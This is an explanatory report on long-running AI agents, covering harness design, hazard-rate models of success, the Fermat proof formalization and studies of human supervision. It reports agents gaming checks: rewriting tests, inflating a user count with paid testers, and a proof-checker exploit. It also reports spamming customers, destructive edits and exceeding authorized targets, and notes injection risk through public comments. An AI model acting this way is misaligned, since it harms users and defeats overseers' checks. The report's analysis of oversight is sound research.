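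The second model can't run commands or open files. It sees only what the agent puts into the conversation, so it may accept a misleading report or a test that checks the wrong thing. Anthropic suggests adding restrictions to the condition, such as "no other test file is modified", which would rule out passing a test by rewriting it. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says that its agent, Codex, can work for many hours and stops when it is "confident" that it has met the condition. *Follow a goal* calls such a run "a background task you don't need to monitor".

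An agent's confidence in its work is weak evidence that the work is done. Anthropic found that agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, so its engineers had a separate agent check the work, one that could click through the finished program. At first, this checker found real problems but approved the work anyway. It became much more useful after several rounds of adjustment. When another agent built a music program, the checker found that the recording button switched on and off but captured no sound, and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

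### Subagents and checkpoints

Delegating work to subagents saves space in the lead agent's context window. In Claude Code, a subagent starts with its own context, reads what it needs and returns a summary. If ten subagents each read 100,000 tokens and return 2,000, the lead agent's history grows by 20,000 tokens instead of a million. But the lead agent can't see what those summaries omit, and a rule the user types into the main chat reaches a subagent only if the lead agent passes it on.

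Long runs also have to survive crashes. Anthropic's hosted agents originally kept the session, the harness and the working files in one container, an isolated environment on a server, and lost the session if the container failed. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company moved each session's record outside the container. After a crash, a new harness can read the record and continue from the last event. The full record also lets an agent look up details that a compaction removed, provided it detects that something is missing.

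Restoring a saved session doesn't undo what the agent has done elsewhere, such as sending an email. If the harness crashes after the agent acts but before recording the action, the agent may repeat it. Restoring an old version of the code can also erase changes people have made in the meantime. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone.

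### Longer runs from the same model

Anthropic tested how much the harness contributes by giving Claude Opus 4.5 the same one-sentence request in two setups. The request was for a tool that makes simple video games. Working alone, the agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. With a planner and a separate checker, it produced one that Anthropic's engineer could play, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. That run took six hours, according to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*. Both runs used the same model, so the difference came from the harness and the extra spending, though this was a single comparison.

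Agentpedia describes a similar contrast in a July 2026 OpenAI experiment in which agents explored unfamiliar games without instructions. The same model behaved very differently when the harness kept its reasoning between actions and compacted older material instead of dropping it. The chipmaker AMD also reported gains without retraining a model. Agents resolved 6% of reported issues in one of its software products in October 2025 and 75% in June 2026 (Moore, 2026, *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*). AMD credits better-defined objectives and learning from failures, though the models it used may also have improved.

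Better models make some of these measures unnecessary. Opus 4.5 no longer rushed, so Anthropic could drop the fresh starts. With Opus 4.6, its engineers also stopped dividing projects into short stages, and the agent building the music program worked coherently for over two hours. More structure isn't always better, either. Moore reports that the software company Asana got better results from a five-sentence prompt than from a more elaborate setup.

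Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file listing the tasks. A vendor can therefore lengthen its runs without releasing a new model, by compacting more reliably or by restarting the agent whenever it stops too soon. Longer runs do cost more. The music program took about four hours and cost $124, so a week of continuous work at that rate would cost about $5,200.

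## What tests show about the work long runs produce

A short script can restart an agent for as long as someone pays the bill, so a week-long run proves little about the work done during that week. Agents were far less capable when the research company Answer.AI spent a month testing Devin, but the results, published in January 2025, include an extreme example. Answer.AI asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that didn't support this, and Devin kept trying for more than a day. Devin completed three of the 20 tasks in the trial and failed 14, and the other three were inconclusive.

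### How a small hourly risk adds up

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each hour of making a fatal error, meaning one that ruins the result and that nobody repairs. If the risk in each hour is independent of the others, the chances of getting through 30 hours and through eight days (192 hours) are

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55 \qquad\qquad 0.98^{192} \approx 0.02$$

The agent's chance of success drops to one half after about 34 hours, which is its half-life. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's data and found that a constant failure rate fitted about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent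 succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and that the length for 99% success is about a seventieth. For the best AI model of the time, METR had measured a ratio of one quarter at 80%, which differs from the predicted third by less than the margin of error.

Ord's rate applies to each minute a person would need for the task, not to each minute the agent runs. An agent working at four times human speed does 120 hours of human work in a 30-hour run. If the 2% risk applies to each of those 120 hours, the chance of success is 9%, compared with 55% if it applies only to the 30 hours of running time. Time spent waiting for a program to finish would add no risk.

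The model fits a task with many steps, where failing any one step means failing the whole task. Ord took the good fit as a sign that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. If tests catch nine errors out of ten and the agent repairs every error they catch, the hourly risk falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to 94% over 30 hours and 68% over eight days. The errors that the tests miss still accumulate.

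Starting again can also help. Three independent attempts at the 30-hour job would have a 91% chance of producing at least one success, though someone or something would still have to identify it. But attempts at the same task are far from independent, as METR's breakdown for GPT-5 showed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which an agent's runs at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

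### Does the risk fall as the work goes on?

Ord has since dropped the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk change during a task. Written in terms of *h*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve is

$$S(t) = 0.5^{(t/h)^k}$$

Here *S* is the chance of completing a task of length *t*. If *k* is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's original model. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the risk rises. Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord, whose *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts most agents at around 0.6.

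The choice of *k* has little effect near the half-life but a large effect far from it. Every curve in the table has a half-life of 34 hours.

| Length of task | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 92% | 83% |
| 30 hours | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| 192 hours | 2% | 14% | 27% |

If an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, it has a much better chance of completing eight-day tasks but is less reliable on short ones. Neither effect is well established. Hamilton found that a curve with falling risk fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for seven others. Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

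A more basic problem is that the average risk of failure can fall over time even if no task becomes safer. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk per hour and the other half 20%. The average risk in the first hour is 10.5%. After ten hours, most of the riskier tasks have failed, so the average hourly risk among the remaining tasks is about 3%. Zhao proves that curves like METR's, however precisely measured, can't rule out a risk that rises within each task.

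Repeated runs offer a way around this. If the risk of failure is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row at a one-hour task as once at a four-hour task. The task length at which it has an even chance of four straight successes should then be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. In METR's data, that length is shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, which would mean that the risk rises as the task goes on, the reverse of Hamilton's finding.

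That result assumes the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on two open models, using a synthetic task in which a program could check every step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. The longer lists of material in the prompt seemed to cause most of the drop in one model and about half in the other. Long tasks may therefore be harder from the start, which would make the risk appear to rise even if it didn't. Nobody can yet use tests on tasks of a few hours to show that a week-long run would be reliable or unreliable.

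### Research tasks at OpenAI

The alternative is to count successes on real work. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its own research staff, who use agents heavily. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model. An average over all research tasks is therefore a poor guide to how agents will do on a particular job.

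Some of the remaining 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks may have succeeded with help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two months earlier, reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Those hours are estimated task lengths, not run lengths.

In the September study, an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have made the agents look better, because tasks with clear outcomes are easier to automate. Still, these were jobs that researchers wanted done, often in a large and unfamiliar codebase, so they are better evidence about daily work than a test made of self-contained problems.

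By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* argues that this doesn't show a 3.1-fold increase in scientific output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. The same objection applies to run length, since it measures the time an agent uses rather than the work it produces, and an agent that wastes half its time takes longer to do the same work.

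### A day in charge of a business

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a small but detailed trial of work with no obvious finishing point. An agent ran for 24 hours on its own Mac with full administrator rights. It had an email address, a working iPhone app called GutCheck, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. Its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

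The agent made 1,129 tool calls. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and there was no new revenue. The agent began well, reviewing the business and making several sound changes to the code, but then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot detection kept it off sites such as Reddit, and login errors hindered paid advertising. Eventually it hired 50 testers through a user-testing service to inflate the user count, and gave them an incentive to pay for the app. It also sent existing users a lot of unwanted email, and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours before making the app free.

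The headline loss of $447 is more than the cash that left the accounts. The two balances fell from $350 to $250.50, and the $99.50 difference was exactly the price of the tester campaign. Bottleneck Labs charted the agent's net worth as well as its cash, so the other $347.50 presumably reflects costs or obligations beyond the money spent. The cash loss was small, and the result would be just as poor without it.

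This was one run of one model, and Bottleneck caused some of the obstacles itself, including a faulty payment connection that it hadn't tested properly. Few people could make a small app profitable in a day, either. The trial is more useful for showing what the agent did once honest methods stopped working. It had no test to pass, and its only signs of progress were a few numbers that it could change by buying them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes related behavior in the same model. In an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while its successor never did.

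The 24-hour run includes about three hours in which the agent did nothing because Chrome had used up the computer's memory and frozen the machine. Bottleneck found no sign that the agent was aware of the problem.

### From eleven days to thirty hours

Two of Anthropic's reports from 2026 describe runs on the same task, which was to *formalize* Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it, in this case in a language called Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The first run, in August, took eleven days. In November, Anthropic wrote that its newer model had done it in 30 hours, a figure rounded up from the 28.7-hour run by 1,000 agents.

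If a longer run meant a more capable agent, the August system would be about nine times better than the November one. The opposite is nearer the truth, although the two jobs weren't identical. The theorem was the same, but the second team had a head start from the earlier results and was much larger. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts the August team at "dozens". Had there been 50, they could have worked at most

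$$50 \times 264 \text{ hours} = 13{,}200 \text{ agent-hours}$$

against at most 28,700 for the second team. The faster run may therefore have used more agent time in total, and nobody can say from the published figures how much of the speedup came from the better model.

The eleven-day figure is also somewhat arbitrary. It excludes several earlier attempts, which failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The count began when Anthropic switched to a harness built on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. Excluding boilerplate, about 7% of the final proof comes from the failed attempts. The agents also estimated time poorly. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major component, which they finished that evening.

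OpenAI reported a similar shortening on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing time by success rate gives 55 minutes of agent time per completed task for the new model and 114 for the old. The timings come from what OpenAI calls latency simulations, so they may not match what a user would see. OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra* also reports that, in a customer's test, the newer model filled in a 50-tab workbook in half the time, though this is a single example that OpenAI chose for its own marketing.

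### Why machine-checked work suits long runs

The Fermat proof has 29,511 theorems, each of which depends on others. If each had a 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be less than one in a trillion. Lean removes nearly all of that risk by rejecting any step that doesn't follow logically. When an agent makes an error, it has to try again instead of carrying the error into later theorems. An agent that joins on the ninth day can also use a theorem from the second day without knowing its proof.

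Lean doesn't show whether a statement is worth proving, so the agents could have wasted days trying to prove something false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents usually checked each other's statements before starting work and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's planned argument, and the second agent agreed and dropped the plan. The humans wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on what to do first.

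Checking the proof took very little human effort compared with producing it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled the code, ran a separate checking program on it, and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof "checks out". At more than 13 million lines, the proof is far too long for anyone to read, but a reader mainly needs to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's theorem and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. Fortune called Cursor's browser buggy and incomplete, but that judgment was harder to reach and easier to dispute because no one has a complete definition of a correct browser.

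Even a proof checker can accept a bogus proof. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents one, a few lines long, that Lean accepted. The security company found a function for cutting up text that gave one answer under Lean's logic and a different one when run as compiled code. The two answers contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. The exploit works only if a proof trusts compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra assumption. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard assumptions, so the bug doesn't affect it. But an agent that searches for days for anything the checker will accept might find a flaw like this, so someone still has to inspect the list of assumptions.

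Most software is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a business. Compilers and test suites catch many errors, but only the kinds somebody thought to test for, and a program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or impossible to maintain. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs in 2025, they noticed that agents struggled most when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information. Better models have surely narrowed the gap between these tasks and others, but OpenAI's figures of 79% on training-run checks and about 25% on complex inference code suggest it hasn't closed.

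This affects how much harm a duration cap would do. Requiring someone to renew the Fermat run every day would have done little harm, since every finished theorem was already saved and Anthropic's staff were already checking on the run. It would also have caught few mathematical errors, because Lean was already detecting them. In the GutCheck trial, a person who checked after 12 hours could have prevented all six price changes. So a cap seems most useful for open-ended work, which is also where long runs currently produce the least.

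### What a vendor would have to disclose

To check a claim about a long run, an outsider needs the prompt, the interventions, the failed attempts, the cost and the output. The August Fermat run comes closer to this standard than most. The table compares the information available about it with what a reader would want to know.

| Disclosure | What it would settle | The August Fermat run |
|---|---|---|
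| Prompt and starting material | How much of the job people had already done | The goal theorem, the harness and the earlier projects it drew on, including 106 adapted files |
| Interventions, with times | The longest stretch the agents worked alone | "Occasional" instructions, with examples |
| Failed attempts | Whether the result was typical or lucky | "A number" of early failures and their share of the final proof |
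| Cost | Whether a customer could afford to repeat it | About six billion output tokens |
| Output | Whether the work is any good | The complete proof, which anyone can download and check |

At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, six billion would cost $240,000. The August run probably cost more, because its model was roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, which was more expensive. The figure also excludes input tokens, and agents process far more of those than they output. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than the £1 million his own project received.

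Publishing the output is often the hardest condition to meet. Stripe can't be expected to release 50 million lines of payment software so that the public can inspect a migration. A vendor could instead let an outside engineer examine the code under a confidentiality agreement, or report how much of the code the customer was still using three months later, which would be more informative than the line count.

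Vendors could easily disclose the number of failed attempts without revealing customer secrets. If a vendor reported that three out of ten 30-hour runs had succeeded, a buyer who assumed a constant error rate could calculate that the agent had about a 4% risk of fatal error per hour and would complete a 10-hour job about two times in three. These would be rough estimates, because ten runs is a small sample.

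## Background agents, and how people supervise them

How often a person steps in during a run depends partly on the product's design. The original GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool from 2021, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. Chatbots later wrote whole programs on request but still needed a new message after every reply. A *background agent* takes a job, does the work on a remote machine or out of sight, and leaves a result for the user to review.

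Devin worked this way from its launch in 2024, and four competitors followed in May 2025 alone.

| Date | Product | How a job starts | Where the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Cognition's Devin | A chat message | Cognition's cloud |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's cloud version of Codex | A request in ChatGPT | OpenAI's cloud |
| May 2025 | GitHub's Copilot coding agent | A task assigned from a project's to-do list | GitHub's cloud |
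| May 2025 | Google's Jules (public beta) | A request on its website | Google's cloud |
| May 2025 | Cursor's background agents, now "cloud agents" | A request in the code editor | Cursor's cloud |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code on the web | A request in a browser | Anthropic's cloud |
| November 2025 | OpenClaw | A message in a chat app, or a schedule | The user's own computer |
| September 2026 | Meta's Muse | A request to the agent | A dedicated cloud computer |
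| September 2026 | OpenAI's Dots | A request, or nothing at all | A cloud computer for each agent |

The coding agents usually hand back their work before anyone relies on it. OpenClaw, Muse and Dots can also act directly in a person's accounts, which makes them harder to supervise.

### One job, from request to review

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that discount codes fail when typed in lower case. An engineer describes the bug in two sentences and assigns it to a background agent. The service starts a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own files and programs, and copies the shop's source code onto it. The agent finds and corrects the faulty comparison, adds a test for lower-case discount codes and runs all the other tests.

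At 9:25 the agent opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that shows every added and deleted line next to an explanation. It passes the project's automatic checks. The engineer reads it at 11:30 and notices that the fix would merge two different offers in the shop, which have the codes SAVE10 and save10. The engineer leaves a comment, the agent revises the change in five minutes, and the engineer reads it again and adds it to the shop's code.

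The agent worked for half an hour, and the engineer spent perhaps fifteen minutes. The change sat unread for two hours, which did no harm because customers were still using the old code. But in the billing example, the new code could go live at midnight and send out invoices all weekend. With a pull request, a person checks the work before it has consequences, so the length of the run matters less than what the agent can reach during it. A virtual machine doesn't provide this protection if it also holds the password to the customer database.

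Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), the announcement of a talk by two Cursor engineers, explains why Cursor moved its agents off programmers' machines. Local agents competed for the machine's resources, couldn't verify their own work, and limited people to one or two tasks at a time. An agent with its own virtual machine can open a browser and test its changes. By May 2026, these agents produced more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merged into its own code. That figure excludes rejected pull requests and counts a one-line fix the same as a new feature.

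Someone still has to read these changes. When Asana rewrote its old tests, up to four agents worked in separate copies of the code. According to the *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, an engineer checked their progress twice a day and reviewed every proposed change before it was merged. The job took two weeks and required a week and a half of "engineering effort". If that means the engineer's time, supervising up to four agents took about three quarters of the engineer's working hours.

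### Agents that start without a new prompt

Each of these jobs began with a person's request. In March 2026 Cursor released Automations, which start an agent when a chosen event occurs. Possible triggers include a code change, a message in the workplace chat app Slack and a timer (AI Directory, 2026). If a server fails at night, for example, an alert can start an agent that searches the logs and recent code changes and then notifies the engineer on call. Particle.news' *Cursor Launches Automations to Orchestrate Always-On Coding Agents* relays Cursor's report that it was running hundreds of automations an hour.

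Cursor added *subscriptions* in August. Unlike an automation, which starts an agent, a subscription lets an agent already on a job pause until there is news about it. The agent subscribes to a source such as a Slack thread and, according to Cursor, "wakes when something happens". Cursor's cloud agents automatically subscribe to the pull requests they open, so they can fix failed checks and respond to comments from other bots. A user can also tell an agent to check a thread every hour until feedback arrives. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which logs changes to Cursor's documentation, adds GitHub and the project tracker Linear to the services an agent can wait on.

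Subscriptions make run length harder to define. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes on Monday morning and opens a pull request at 10:00. A check fails at 10:40, and the agent spends six minutes on a repair. At 4:00 that afternoon a security bot comments, and the agent spends eight minutes responding. At 9:00 on Tuesday a colleague's change conflicts with the agent's, and resolving the conflict takes another six minutes. The agent has worked for 40 minutes over almost a day in response to one human message, and a rule that stopped any session after an hour would never have applied.

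They also change who can influence the agent. New comments and Slack messages become part of the model's input, so a stranger who can comment on a public project may be able to affect an agent that its owner has stopped watching. The model has to distinguish the stranger's comment from the owner's instructions, which arrive through similar channels.

In the same release, Cursor changed how people correct an agent while it works. A new message now waits until the agent's next tool call instead of interrupting the current action. This avoids half-finished edits, but a correction sent during a ten-minute command could arrive ten minutes late. Users can also hold a message until the end of the turn, which suits follow-ups that aren't urgent.

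### Personal agents

In July 2025, OpenAI offered a version of delegated work to people who don't program. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) described an agent with its own computer that could plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients, and would ask the user to log in to websites when necessary. Each job still began with a request, whereas the personal agents of 2026 are meant to keep running between requests. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) groups OpenAI's Dots with OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Meta's Muse as agents that retain context and keep working over time.

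Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, and OpenAI followed with Dots on September 29. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that Muse is free for most uses, with subscriptions for heavier users. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, work directly on their owner's laptop. OpenAI first offered them on its more expensive plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) that the agents needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people used them. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus plan at no extra cost and said more efficient models had made this possible.

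When a dot has no task, it looks for one. According to Riley, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only during this "proactive research", so it can't send messages or change anything. Any action that could affect an account or share information must first pass a check called auto-review, and a separate monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. In one early test, a dot found that its owner had forgotten to bill a publication. It prepared the invoice, then waited for the owner's approval before sending it.

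This arrangement gives the agent a lot of freedom to look but much less to act, which seems sensible because a sent email can't wait for review the way a pull request can. If every invoice needs approval, though, the owner is back to approving actions one at a time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought television and starts a refund request "once you approve". It also describes one that helps build a website for a small business and then keeps looking for leads as the business grows. That second job has no end point, much like the one in the GutCheck trial, where the agent ended up sending customers unwanted email.

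From the start, owners could open a dot's computer and watch it. The December update added an activity view, where they can see background work and stop or redirect it. Ortiz, who had been skeptical of such agents, set one up with almost no effort and was amazed by what it noticed unprompted. That is a good reason to use the product, but owners also have little reason to open the activity view when an agent is useful with so little attention.

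### How people supervised Claude Code

The most detailed public study of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's, from February 2026, which predates Dots and Muse. Its main data come from Claude Code, where the company can follow entire sessions. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. In the API data, it could see individual actions but could not reliably connect them into sessions.

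The median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. A programmer who sent 50 messages a day would see one turn that long about every four working weeks.

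The figure then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggested that people had returned from hobby projects to narrower work tasks after the holidays, and that newcomers had changed the mix of users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Latent Space noted that the figure recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers with about 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

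That is plausible, and it would mean that people who turn on auto-approve are still paying attention. But many of the 500,000 interruptions in Anthropic's breakdown had little to do with oversight. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If the same breakdown holds for experienced users, they interrupted to add context or correct something in only about 3% of turns.

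The people who reached 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. The auto-approve data cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, five months before the study appeared, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have been comfortable with auto-approve from the beginning. Anthropic compared people at different levels of experience, which can't by itself show that experience made anyone more comfortable with it.

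Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval. These pauses help keep turns short and act as a check that the user doesn't have to remember to perform. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

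Human involvement also fell as the work became harder. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. The share of calls with no sign of a human was therefore about two and a half times as high for complex tasks. The 87% and 67% figures probably overstate human involvement, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw involvement where there was none. They could also understate it, since a customer may review the finished work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

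Most of the actions carried little risk. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. But at that average rate, a run of 1,000 calls would include eight irreversible actions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and code changes are unusually easy to undo. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, the sort of message a personal agent would send.

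### Is there a "deployment overhang"?

Anthropic concluded from these results that there is a significant *deployment overhang*, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, people could safely leave agents alone for longer without waiting for better models. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from this conclusion, which has weaker evidence behind it than the usage figures do.

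The longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each model release. Partly for this reason, Anthropic argued that better models couldn't be the whole explanation and that users were probably also learning to trust the product. But people don't all switch models on release day, and the published curve is a seven-day average. Both would make an increase caused by better models look more gradual than it was.

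Anthropic also studied how its own staff used Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People could step in less and still get better results, but this doesn't show that they could have done so in August with the model they had then, because better models would produce the same pattern even without an overhang.

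The gap between METR's five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 42-minute turn at the 99.9th percentile seems more persuasive at first, but putting both in hours of human work changes the picture. If the agent works at four times human speed, a 42-minute turn covers

$$42 \text{ minutes} \times 4 = 168 \text{ minutes} \approx 2.8 \text{ hours}$$

of human work. At 80% success instead of 50%, the model's horizon would shrink to roughly 50 to 70 minutes, going by the ratio in METR's earlier data. A user who wanted that reliability would therefore have been overreaching with the longest turns, although some of those 42 minutes presumably went on waiting for programs to run.

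There is certainly a gap at the median. By the same conversion, 45 seconds of agent work is about three minutes of human work, far below what the model could do. But most requests may be small. Renaming a button, for example, needs only a short turn, and its length doesn't show whether the user would trust the agent with more.

Anthropic's turn lengths come only from interactive sessions, which is the largest gap in the data. They leave out agents started by a script or a timer, which probably account for many of the longest unattended runs. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), also excludes such use and calls it "a substantial share of activity". The usage figures could therefore understate how much autonomy agents already have and overstate the overhang.

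The turn lengths come from timing the product directly, so they don't depend on Claude's role as the classifier. The judgments about complexity, human involvement and success do depend on Claude's reading of the transcripts, as does the finding that Anthropic's staff got better results with fewer interventions.

A developer could settle the question more directly by randomly assigning similar tasks either to run without interruption or to stop for approval, then comparing the finished work. If the uninterrupted runs did as well, there would be an overhang for tasks of that kind.

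### Newer figures

Anthropic's June study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. These figures suggest that people delegate the details but return often to decide what happens next. Prompts from experts in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

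Outside data on the same product show longer extremes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that measures the output of software teams, found a median turn of one minute in spring 2026 and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. That is about twice Anthropic's January peak, but it isn't clear that turns doubled in length, because Jellyfish's customers are companies and its measure includes time when the agent is idle. In a small sample of the longest turns, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automatic checks, and another checked something every ten minutes without producing output.

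Jellyfish's trend was also less smooth than Anthropic's. The longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using it, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes typical of Opus 4.6. Early users may give a new model unusually ambitious work, so the spike could be due more to who was using the model than to its capabilities.

Jellyfish found that the longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as ordinary ones, and concludes that long-running agents are more productive. But those turns lasted at least 94 minutes. If ordinary turns averaged two minutes, the long ones took at least 47 times as long and so produced less than half as many commits per hour. The length of the turns also partly explains the company's finding that people were barely involved in 83% of the longest ones, since a minute of typing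 is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from OpenAI. It measured how long Codex was active for each user per day, adding together agents that ran at the same time. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee using Codex had 2.5 hours of agent work done. At the 99th percentile, the figure was about 71 hours, 88% more than in early April. That could mean three agents working around the clock or nine working through an eight-hour day. The total doesn't show how long any single agent ran without a person.

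| Data | Who was using the agent | Middle of the range | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to January 2026 | All interactive Claude Code users | 45 seconds per turn | Over 45 minutes (99.9th percentile) |
| Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 | Companies using Claude Code | 1 minute per turn | 94 minutes (99.9th percentile) |
| Johnston and colleagues, June 2026 | OpenAI employees using Codex | 2.5 agent-hours per day | About 71 agent-hours per day (99th percentile) |

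OpenAI's staff work under unusually favorable conditions, with no usage limits and colleagues who build the product. Most of OpenAI's customers use Codex much less. Only 17.3% of users on its business plans, and fewer than 1% of those on personal plans, had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Those who do use it use it heavily. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex accounted for 64% of the text its enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June.

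The jobs people give agents are growing quickly. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours. By May, the share was 25.6%. A model estimated those hours from a sample of 0.1% of users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". The figures count requests, whether or not Codex completed them. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, which fits a pattern of assigning a large job and then correcting the result.

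Running several agents at once changes the work of supervising them. If five agents each work for ten minutes between stops, one of them needs attention every two minutes on average. In an interview for Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), Quentin Rousseau, the technology chief of the software company Rootly, said the difference between a hard day's work and managing agents was like that between running a marathon and watching a gripping TV series: "One tires you out and the other keeps you up all night." In the week before June 11, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point. About two thirds of outside users never had more than one.

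## Why customers pay for unsupervised work

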